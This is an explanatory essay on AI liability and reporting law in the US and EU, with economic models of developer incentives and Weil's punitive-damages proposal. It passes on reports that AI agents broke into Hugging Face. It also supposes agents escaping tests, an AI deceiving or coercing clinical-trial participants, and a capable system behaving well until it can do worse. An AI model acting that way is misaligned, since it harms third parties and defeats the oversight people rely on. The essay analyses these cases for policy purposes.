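# Legal liability and reporting requirements as tools for AI safety: what each costs and how each affects the speed of development

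## What liability and reporting requirements are, and where the law stands

Governments can use liability and reporting requirements to push AI developers towards safer products. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which injured people enforce by suing afterwards. A reporting requirement, also called a disclosure mandate, is a legal duty to disclose specified facts to the public or a government body. An AI developer might have to report a new model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards around it, or an accident after its release.

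American senators heard arguments for both liability and reporting requirements on 30 September 2026, at a hearing prompted in part by an incident in July. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted AI companies to face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked companies and the federal government to tell the public more about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and what has gone wrong. A legislature could adopt both ideas, but they differ in who enforces them and what they cost. A common view is that liability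 slows AI development more than reporting does.

### One attack under each tool

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and to write the code that shuts the network down. The hospital cancels operations for a week and pays specialists to rebuild its systems. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to a hospital further away, and she suffers brain damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented. Police never find the attacker. Even if they did, he would almost certainly be judgment-proof, meaning that his assets and insurance would not cover the full damages. So the patient and the hospital seek compensation from the company that developed the model.

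In the United States, their claims fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract and comes mostly from state courts. A successful claimant receives damages, money meant to compensate for the loss. If the defendant behaved very badly, the court can add punitive damages to punish or deter.

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, under which a defendant is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. The patient has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care to people in her position, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of injury. Brain damage clearly qualifies, but the duty is less certain because she never dealt with the company. To show a lack of care, she needs evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done, which might include testing the model's hacking ability before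 release or blocking requests like the attacker's. Few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), so the court would largely be setting the standard itself.

Causation may be the hardest part. If the attacker could have got the same code from a rival's model, the developer's carelessness arguably made no difference. Courts also often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. Separately, many American courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as the hospital's lost income from cancelled operations.

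Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts have long applied this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If they applied it to AI models, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had spent a year on safety testing. The patient would still have to prove causation and damage, so she would still face the difficulty with the rival's model.

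Product liability is the body of rules on defective products. In its strict form, the claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The difficulty is then in proving the defect. A model that writes code on request is working as its maker intended, so the patient's lawyers would have to argue that its design is defective. In many American states, that means showing that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as the same model with a filter for hacking requests. This is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable care, so strict liability and negligence differ less in design cases than their names suggest. A court might also have to decide first whether software counts as a product.

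A reporting law would have applied to the same company months before the attack. A law like California's requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits severe risks, and to disclose a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. The attack might also count as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within a fixed time. In California the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. The law would not compensate the patient, but it would give a state agency information to act on. Anyone else could also act on the information that the developer has to publish.

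Liability works through the courts after harm has occurred, and its cost can't be known in advance. A claim might be for millions of dollars if one patient is injured, or billions if the same code is used against forty hospitals. A reporting duty applies both before and after harm, through publication or an agency, and its cost is roughly fixed: the work of preparing the documents, plus a fine for failing to. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's law limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When damage exceeds $1 billion, the fine is at most a thousandth of it. The cap applies only to what the state can charge a company for breaking the reporting law, not to what victims can claim in tort.

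### Disclosure and the duties bundled with it

A pure disclosure duty requires developers to report what they do, but not to change it. A developer that did almost no testing of its model's hacking ability could comply by accurately reporting that. Few proposals for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are limited to disclosure.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (Republican, California), is a good example of the mixture. Large developers would have to "publish and follow" plans for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). They would also have to report incidents and undergo third-party audits. Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions (court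 orders to do or stop doing something).

Requiring a company to follow its safety framework can slow releases much more than requiring it only to disclose the framework. Suppose the framework promises three weeks of outside testing before every release. If the law only requires disclosure, the company can shorten the test to one week and publish the change. If the law requires the company to follow its framework, releasing after one week is a violation, and a court could block the release. Audits also add delay because outside auditors need time and access. Anyone who measures how much "reporting" delays AI therefore has to state which of these duties they counted.

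Some bills also link reporting to liability through a safe harbour, which is protection from some liability in return for meeting conditions such as disclosure or certification.

### Three speeds

"Slowing AI down" can mean slowing research and training, release, or adoption. Research and training is the work of building more capable models. Release is when companies offer finished models to users, and the release delay is the time between having a model ready and offering it. Adoption is when hospitals, banks and everyone else start using released models.

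Research, release and adoption can slow down independently. A company that holds back a finished model for two months can use it during that time to help build the next one, so release slows but research does not. A hospital's lawyers may keep it from using a model that has been on sale for a year, which slows only adoption.

Whether a law affects the speed of research, release or adoption depends largely on what triggers it. A rule that developers must complete safety procedures before training directly affects research. A duty to publish a report with each new model affects release. Rules about who pays for harm when a business deploys somebody else's model affect adoption, and Eastland describes American law as unsettled on how to divide liability between the companies that design AI systems and those that deploy them.

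Product liability normally starts when a product is sold, so it doesn't cover harm done in the laboratory before then. Recent incidents with AI agents have drawn attention to this gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) extends the debate over responsibility to harm during testing, before any commercial deployment. Negligence law doesn't require a sale, so a company whose experiment damages a stranger's computers can be sued even if it has never sold the model. In principle, liability can therefore apply to research and training, but only when the research itself harms someone outside the company.

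### California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to enacting a much heavier law before it settled on reporting. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. ZwillGen lists what the later law left out:

- safety procedures that developers had to have in place before training a model
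- annual audits by third parties
- a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents
- the ability to shut a covered model down completely
- penalties calculated as a percentage of computing cost, so that the fine grew with the size of the training run

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, to lead a study of how the state should govern the technology. The study came out in June as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report took no position on any particular bill. Its guiding phrase was "trust but verify", and its principles favoured published information about models, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and a system for reporting harms that appear once people are using a model. Its eight key principles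 did not include making developers pay for harm.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, drew heavily on that study. Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Wiener told NBC News, in remarks quoted by Schwarcz and Wolff, that SB 1047 was "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 was "more focused on transparency".

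His description is fair for the penalties but rather loose for the rest of SB 1047. The bill also required training procedures, audits and a shutdown mechanism, which are rules of conduct, and its 72-hour deadline was a reporting duty. Because the bill combined all of these, its defeat is weak evidence of how lawmakers or companies regard liability alone. The expert study doesn't fully explain the outcome, since it endorsed third-party evaluation and the final law dropped the annual audits.

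California also has a liability rule, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. As National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) summarises it, when a claimant sues over harm attributed to AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent had broken into the hospital without human instruction, its developer could still contest duty, care and causation, but could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

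### Liability law in the United States

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute on who pays when an AI system causes harm. Claims rest on state tort law and a few state statutes, such as California's. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, seems unlikely to block claims against companies that provide generative AI. In an opinion piece, *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write that the law is "generally acknowledged" not to cover these companies because their own models help produce the content. No Supreme Court ruling settles the point. Schonander and MacCarthy add that defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies are under way and that one has ended in a settlement.

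The Trump administration has been content to rely on this existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argue that it would work better than new rules. Legal experts she consulted doubt that it is strong enough, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told her that it is not even settled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. The administration has also demanded reporting. On 9 October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but did not specify the consequences if they didn't.

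Several proposals would replace some of this uncertainty with legislation. The broadest is the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released on 18 March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that developers would face claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty. The draft would remove several of the obstacles in the hospital case. Recoverable harm would include financial harm, which helps the hospital. The patient would not have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A developer and a deployer who both contributed to the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so the claimant could collect the whole sum from either. The draft would also repeal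 Section 230 after two years and fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for not taking part in mandatory federal evaluations. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it on 24 March, and it has no legal force.

Two narrower proposals followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. On 7 October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in the House. It would make it easier for third parties (people with no contract with the developer, like the stroke patient) to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.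 The CLAIM Act also began as a draft for discussion, and Congress has enacted neither proposal.

These bills have little time left. Any that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the legislation they are preparing covers company liability. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*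 (2026) reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. A federal liability law in 2027 would therefore need support from Republicans such as Hawley, and probably a change of mind from Trump.

States may act sooner. In New Jersey, a pending bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for any injury to a user, even if the provider had "exercised all reasonable care". The bill has been with the Assembly Appropriations Committee since 19 October, and neither house has passed it, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill defines a provider to include anyone who makes a chatbot available, so a shop with a customer-service bot on its website might be liable alongside the developer. That would add to the cost of adopting a chatbot as well as releasing one. The bill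 would do little for the stroke patient, since she never used the model.

### Liability law in the European Union

The EU has gone further, through product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, though Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives the wording as "on or after". Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules, and the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years.

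The directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. American courts have yet to settle whether software is a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Liability is strict, and the directive also eases the burden of proof. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective until the company proves otherwise. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that recoverable harm now includes medically recognised psychological injury, and that the old financial caps are gone.

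In the hospital case, the patient could sue but the hospital could not, because only natural persons (human beings, not companies or institutions) may claim. The patient would still have to persuade a court that a model which helps an attacker lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody has tested that argument under the new rules. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a hacker exploited a vulnerability. That rule clearly applies to the maker of insecure hospital software, but less clearly to the developer of a model that the hacker used as a tool.

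EU governments are at different stages of putting the new Product Liability Directive into national law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Germany was well advanced in October and Spain was at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had yet to publish a draft law. Britain, which is outside the EU, is moving in the same direction more slowly. Its Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

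Europe has no common AI liability rules for claims outside the directive, such as the hospital's own. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault-based law by giving claimants access to evidence and a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, Italy has since adopted similar measures in a decree that took effect on 30 September 2026 and also lets victims sue the liability insurer directly.

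The European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October, and the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialists want the directive back, while Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That Act sets safety and transparency duties and backs them with fines, but it does not give the hospital a claim for damages.

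## How liability changes a developer's decisions

Lawsuits come after the harm, so liability can prevent harm only through what a developer expects to pay while it is still deciding how to test and release a model. Economists describe that decision with a short formula. The developer spends an amount x on precautions. The chance of serious harm is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar usually reduces it by less than the dollar before. H is the size of the harm in dollars. Society bears both the cost of the precautions and the expected harm, so the best level of care is the x that minimises

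x + p(x)·H

A developer that looks only at its own costs leaves out any harm it doesn't expect to pay for. If s is the share paid, meaning the fraction of the harm that it expects to pay for, it will choose x to minimise

x + s·p(x)·H

The last term, s·p(x)·H, is the developer's expected liability. When s is 1, the two formulas are identical, and the developer takes the right amount of care out of self-interest. When s is 0.3, a precaution that prevents $10 million of expected harm saves the developer only $3 million. The developer will therefore reject the precaution if it costs more than $3 million, even though society would gain from it at any cost below $10 million.

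### An example with three levels of testing

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause $10 billion of harm. It can skip safety testing, run standard tests for $40 million, or run extended tests for $120 million. These numbers are invented. The last two rows of the table assume that the share paid is 0.3 and that courts regard standard testing as reasonable care.

| | No testing | Standard testing | Extended testing |
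|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $0 | $40 million | $120 million |
| Chance of harm | 2% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Expected harm | $200 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| Total cost to society | $200 million | $140 million | $200 million |
| Developer's cost under strict liability | $60 million | $70 million | $144 million |
| Developer's cost under negligence | $60 million | $40 million | $120 million |

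Standard testing is best for society. Extended testing costs another $80 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the developer will skip testing, because the standard tests cost $40 million and would reduce its expected liability by only $30 million, from $60 million to $30 million. Under negligence, the same developer will run the standard tests. A careful developer owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so spending the $40 million removes the whole $60 million of expected liability.

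*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) proved a general version of this result for people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Extra care only makes it less likely that they will have to pay under strict liability, whereas enough care means they never have to pay under negligence. In the example, strict liability leads to standard testing only if the share paid is above 40%, while negligence does so above 20%.

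The result depends on courts setting the right standard of care. If they demanded extended testing, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would spend $120 million on tests to avoid liability, which is more care than society needs. A developer that expected to pay for 30% of the harm would do no testing, because its expected liability of $60 million would be less than the cost of the tests. Courts have so few precedents on AI that they could easily cause either outcome.

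It also depends on a careless developer having to pay for every accident, including those that testing would have missed. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless defendant can normally escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. In the example, testing halves the risk, so half of the untested model's accidents would have happened anyway. If courts excuse the developer for that half, skipping the tests costs it 30% of $100 million, or $30 million. That is less than the price of the tests, so it skips them, as it would under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that negligence has no advantage over strict liability in cases like this one.

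In practice, nobody may be able to tell which accidents testing would have prevented. An American claimant usually has to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. If she has only the statistics in the table, the probability that it did is exactly one half, and the standard requires more than that. A court that applies the standard strictly might therefore find the careless developer not liable every time. A more generous court might presume that the missing tests caused the injury, which would restore the advantage of a negligence rule.

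### How many risky releases go ahead

Besides deciding how much to test a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it at all. Economists call the first a choice about the level of care and the second a choice about the level of activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates the difference with driving, where care is how cautiously someone drives each mile and activity is how many miles they drive.

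Negligence does little to limit activity. After standard testing, the model in the example still has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and other people bear this expected harm of $100 million. Suppose the release would earn the developer $90 million before the cost of testing and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer pays $40 million for tests, keeps $50 million and releases the model. Society loses $50 million, because the release earns $90 million but costs $140 million in tests and expected harm. If the developer were strictly liable and expected to have to pay for all the harm, it would bear the whole $140 million and would not release the model.

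A court could in theory treat releasing an AI system as careless in itself, but Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* why he doesn't expect that. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. He thinks they probably wouldn't question the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood AI system either.

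Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that aren't yet standard practice. Under negligence, a developer that has done the usual tests gains nothing in court by inventing a better one, whereas under strict liability any reduction in risk saves it money, and a delay might too. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that a developer unsure of its model's safety should be willing to wait six months for better tools to inspect it.

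These advantages shrink as developers pay for a smaller share of the harm they cause. At 30%, the developer's cheapest option costs $60 million under strict liability and $40 million under negligence. The only additional releases that strict liability would stop are therefore those that would earn between $40 million and $60 million. The releases that still went ahead would be untested and twice as risky. When developers expect to pay for little of the harm they cause, strict liability can lead to slightly fewer releases but less care over each one.

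When the share paid is high, the main argument against strict liability is that it can stop releases that society would want. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence partly because it accounts better for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Suppose the release that earns $90 million also gives users and other businesses $80 million of benefits the developer can't charge for. The release is worth $170 million to society and costs $140 million, so it should go ahead, but a strictly liable developer that expected to pay in full would still cancel it.

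Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that excusing developers from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most to those who create the most risk. He is right about the targeting, but his solution works only if a subsidy of roughly the right size exists when the developer makes its decision. Without one, strict liability could block some releases whose benefits exceed their risks.

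### Why developers expect to pay for only part of the harm

Even a developer with plenty of money can easily end up paying for only 30% of the harm its model causes. This happens if victims sue after 60% of the accidents and win half of those suits.

Many suits fail because the victims can't prove causation, and the stroke patient's suit in the hospital case might be one of them. Some chains of cause and effect are too long for any court to follow. In a hypothetical from Weil, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that harms someone. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but nobody could plausibly sue Meta for it, so Meta would pay nothing under either negligence or strict liability.

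Other victims never sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan mention three reasons: a claim may be worth less than it costs to bring, lawyers' fees may take much of the award, and courts may be so backed up that a case takes years. If an AI agent's mistake costs each of 100,000 people $200, the total harm is $20 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $200. A class action, in which many people sue together, can recover some of these losses. Victims may also discover an injury only after the deadline for suing has passed.

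Courts could in principle make up for suits that are never filed or that fail by awarding higher damages in those that succeed. If developers pay after only 30% of accidents, multiplying the damages by 3.3 restores the right incentive. Economists have long justified punitive damages this way. In the example, the developer would owe about $33 billion for a $10 billion accident, and it may not have that much money.

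### Developers that can't pay

People and companies with limited assets may pay for only part of the harm they cause, even if every victim sues and wins. In Shavell's simplest case, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. To that person, a judgment for $100,000 is no worse than one for $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and might spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

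An AI developer with $3 billion has the same incentives in the testing example as one that pays for 30% of a $10 billion harm. Standard testing would be worth its price only if the developer had more than $4 billion at stake under strict liability, or more than $2 billion under the simple form of negligence. A company the size of Alphabet could pay for a $10 billion accident, but a small company selling an agent built on someone else's model probably couldn't. Even a large developer might be able to pay less than its current market value, because investors would value the company less after a disaster.

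Limited assets weaken a developer's incentive to contain a disaster much more than failed lawsuits do. Suppose an emergency shutdown system costs $20 million and would halve the damage from an accident, from $10 billion to $5 billion, without making accidents any rarer. At a 2% chance of an accident, it prevents $100 million of expected harm. A rich developer that pays for only 30% of its accidents, because the other lawsuits against it fail, would save $30 million, so it would buy the system. A developer with only $3 billion would lose everything in an accident with or without the system, so the system would save it nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan therefore distinguish between paying a fraction of the damages and paying them up to a limit.

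They also find a case in which limited assets lead to too much care. Victims can't collect money that a company has already spent on precautions, so this spending reduces the damages the company pays if an accident bankrupts it. The effect is tiny for the developer with $3 billion. If it spends $40 million on tests and has a 1% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it, the expected saving is $400,000. The effect would matter more for a small company that spent a large part of its assets on safety.

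Several policies could increase what a developer has at stake. A government could require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns that this excludes some companies that ought to operate. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might be able to pay its expected losses of only $100,000 a year, but not the several million dollars that a single accident could cost. Courts could also hold a parent company or shareholders liable, which works best when the parent or shareholders can control what the company does. Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available to pay for harm, and would lead the developer to take more care if the insurer could see how careful it was.

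Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan under which frontier developers would jointly cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. A formula based on measures such as computing power and AI revenue would set each company's share according to its risk. Victims would recover more, but the company that caused the accident would still lose no more than its own assets. The plan would therefore make that company more careful only if its rivals pressed it in advance, or if extra care reduced its share of the damages from other companies' accidents. A formula based on computing power and revenue would do little to reward better testing.

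A developer can also take too little care because it underestimates the risk. Trout finds that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. If the developer in the example believes that every risk is a quarter of its true size, it will expect testing to prevent only $25 million of harm, so it won't spend $40 million on tests even if it expects to pay for every accident. Underestimating the risk by a factor of four has the same effect as expecting to pay for only 25% of the harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

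### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

For the largest harms, the developer would pay for almost none of the damage. Nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the courts from working. In Weil's less extreme example, an AI system kills a million people, and the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. On AXRP, he said he understood that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators put on a life. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the developer, the developer would pay no more if it were ten times worse.

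Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents, or "warning shots". If an AI system caused harm that its developer could pay for, and the way it happened suggested it could easily have been much worse, the court would add damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen, even if the developer hadn't acted maliciously or recklessly.

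Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, and the developer would pay almost none of it. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance of causing a warning accident, such as an agent escaping from a test and damaging another company's computers. To make the developer's expected payment $1 billion, a court would have to charge it $100 billion after the warning accident (1% of $100 billion is $1 billion), in addition to the victims' ordinary compensation.

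In Weil's own, smaller example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks or coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages.

Here Weil doesn't divide by the chance of the accident. With a total charge of $2 billion, the developer would expect to pay for the full $2 billion risk only if the accident were certain. If the accident had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million.

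The formula that Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can be read either way. Each victim's punitive award is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, CP is the victim's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. Suppose the warning accident in the $10 trillion example does $200 million of damage. If CT is estimated before release, when the accident has a 1% chance of happening, it is $2 million. The punitive awards then add up to 100 times N, which is the $100 billion calculated above. But Weil also suggests that courts could base CT on an estimate of the harm the system has done. CT is then $200 million, and the awards add up to only $1 billion. A legislature that adopted the formula would have to specify the estimate made before release, or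 developers in this example would expect to pay only a hundredth of N.

### Accidents that resemble the catastrophe

The last part of the formula, EP / EA, reflects Weil's condition that precautions against the small harm must also reduce the large one. For a particular injury, EP measures how much precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe relative to the victim's expected harm. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average across all the compensable harms the system might cause, so awards are larger for injuries that are closely related to the catastrophe.

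The clinical trial plausibly meets the condition. A developer that wanted to avoid paying damages to deceived patients would have to make its system more honest or supervise it more closely, and either might prevent a worse deception later. A developer whose chatbot gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, however, could correct the error with better medical data, which would do nothing to stop the model from helping someone build a biological weapon. A court applying the formula properly would add little or nothing to the damages for that injury.

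Under the formula, a developer usually can't lower its expected payment by preventing only the warning accidents. If it cuts the chance of a warning accident from 1% to 0.5% but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the charge per accident doubles to $200 billion, and its expected payment is still $1 billion. Weil acknowledges that a developer that eliminated the compensable accidents altogether would pay nothing, however dangerous its model remained.

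Liability has a related difficulty with precautions that reduce only catastrophic risk. In Chen's formal model of liability for AI products, making developers pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can benefit society by reducing excessive autonomy in the products, even if it also discourages some research. But when developers can do research aimed specifically at extreme risk, no liability rule in the model produces the best outcome, and regulation limiting that risk can do better.

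### Courts, missing warnings and limited assets

Weil's proposal would require a large change in American law. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of AI accidents could rarely prove. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom satisfy constitutional due process. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. He answers that some precedents support high multiples and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement. A legislature couldn't override the Constitution, but courts might be more tolerant of high awards if a statute had announced them in advance.

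Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Evaluators would estimate whether the model was capable of following each route to catastrophe, and then how likely it was to do so. The jury would decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that developers would learn much from the resulting awards, which it calls a "very oblique and noisy signal". If a jury's estimate of a 0.01% risk were wrong by a factor of ten, the charge would be $10 billion or $1 trillion instead of $100 billion. Ramakrishnan raises the concern that fear of liability discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks. If so, juries would have less evidence in the cases where they most needed it.

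Weil replies that any safety policy depends on an estimate of the risk, and that regulators have to make theirs before a system's failure has revealed something about the danger. On AXRP, he added that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That holds only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, but half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. The average award would be correct, but a developer with $100 billion would pay only $55 billion on average.

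A more basic objection, which Weil accepts as a real limit, is that a catastrophe might come without any warning accidents. He calculates that punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. He sees no strong reason to expect few warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some will happen, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how many to expect for each catastrophe. Warnings may be especially rare for the systems that worry Weil most because, as he points out, a more capable system might behave well until it had an opportunity to do something much worse. If warnings prove unlikely, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

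Limited assets weaken the proposal even when warnings are common. The $10 trillion example has 100 warning accidents for every catastrophe. If a developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion per accident, the charges for all 100 total at most $1 trillion, a tenth of the harm from the catastrophe. The developer would expect to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk, which is far more than under ordinary damages but still only 10% of the risk.

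Weil proposes making developers carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Courts would begin with a low estimate of what insurers can cover, and a developer could raise that estimate by buying a larger policy. Harms below the new limit would lead to ordinary compensation, and only those above it would count towards punitive damages. In his paper, he assumed a limit of $1 trillion, about 100 times the largest policies he described on AXRP. He told Filan that how much insurers could cover was still an open question.

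## What liability costs AI developers: lawsuits, insurance and redesign

A lawsuit can cost an AI developer much more than the damages a court awards. The developer has to pay lawyers to defend the case and to search its files for documents the other side has a right to see. Executives lose time preparing and giving evidence. The company may pay more for insurance or lose its coverage, and it may have to change its product. Hardly any of these costs have public dollar figures, because most of the suits are still pending and the amounts of the known settlements are not public.

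### Suits over deaths and injuries

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play celebrities and fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after becoming deeply attached to one of the chatbots. She argued that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled her case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas in January 2026. The terms were not available.

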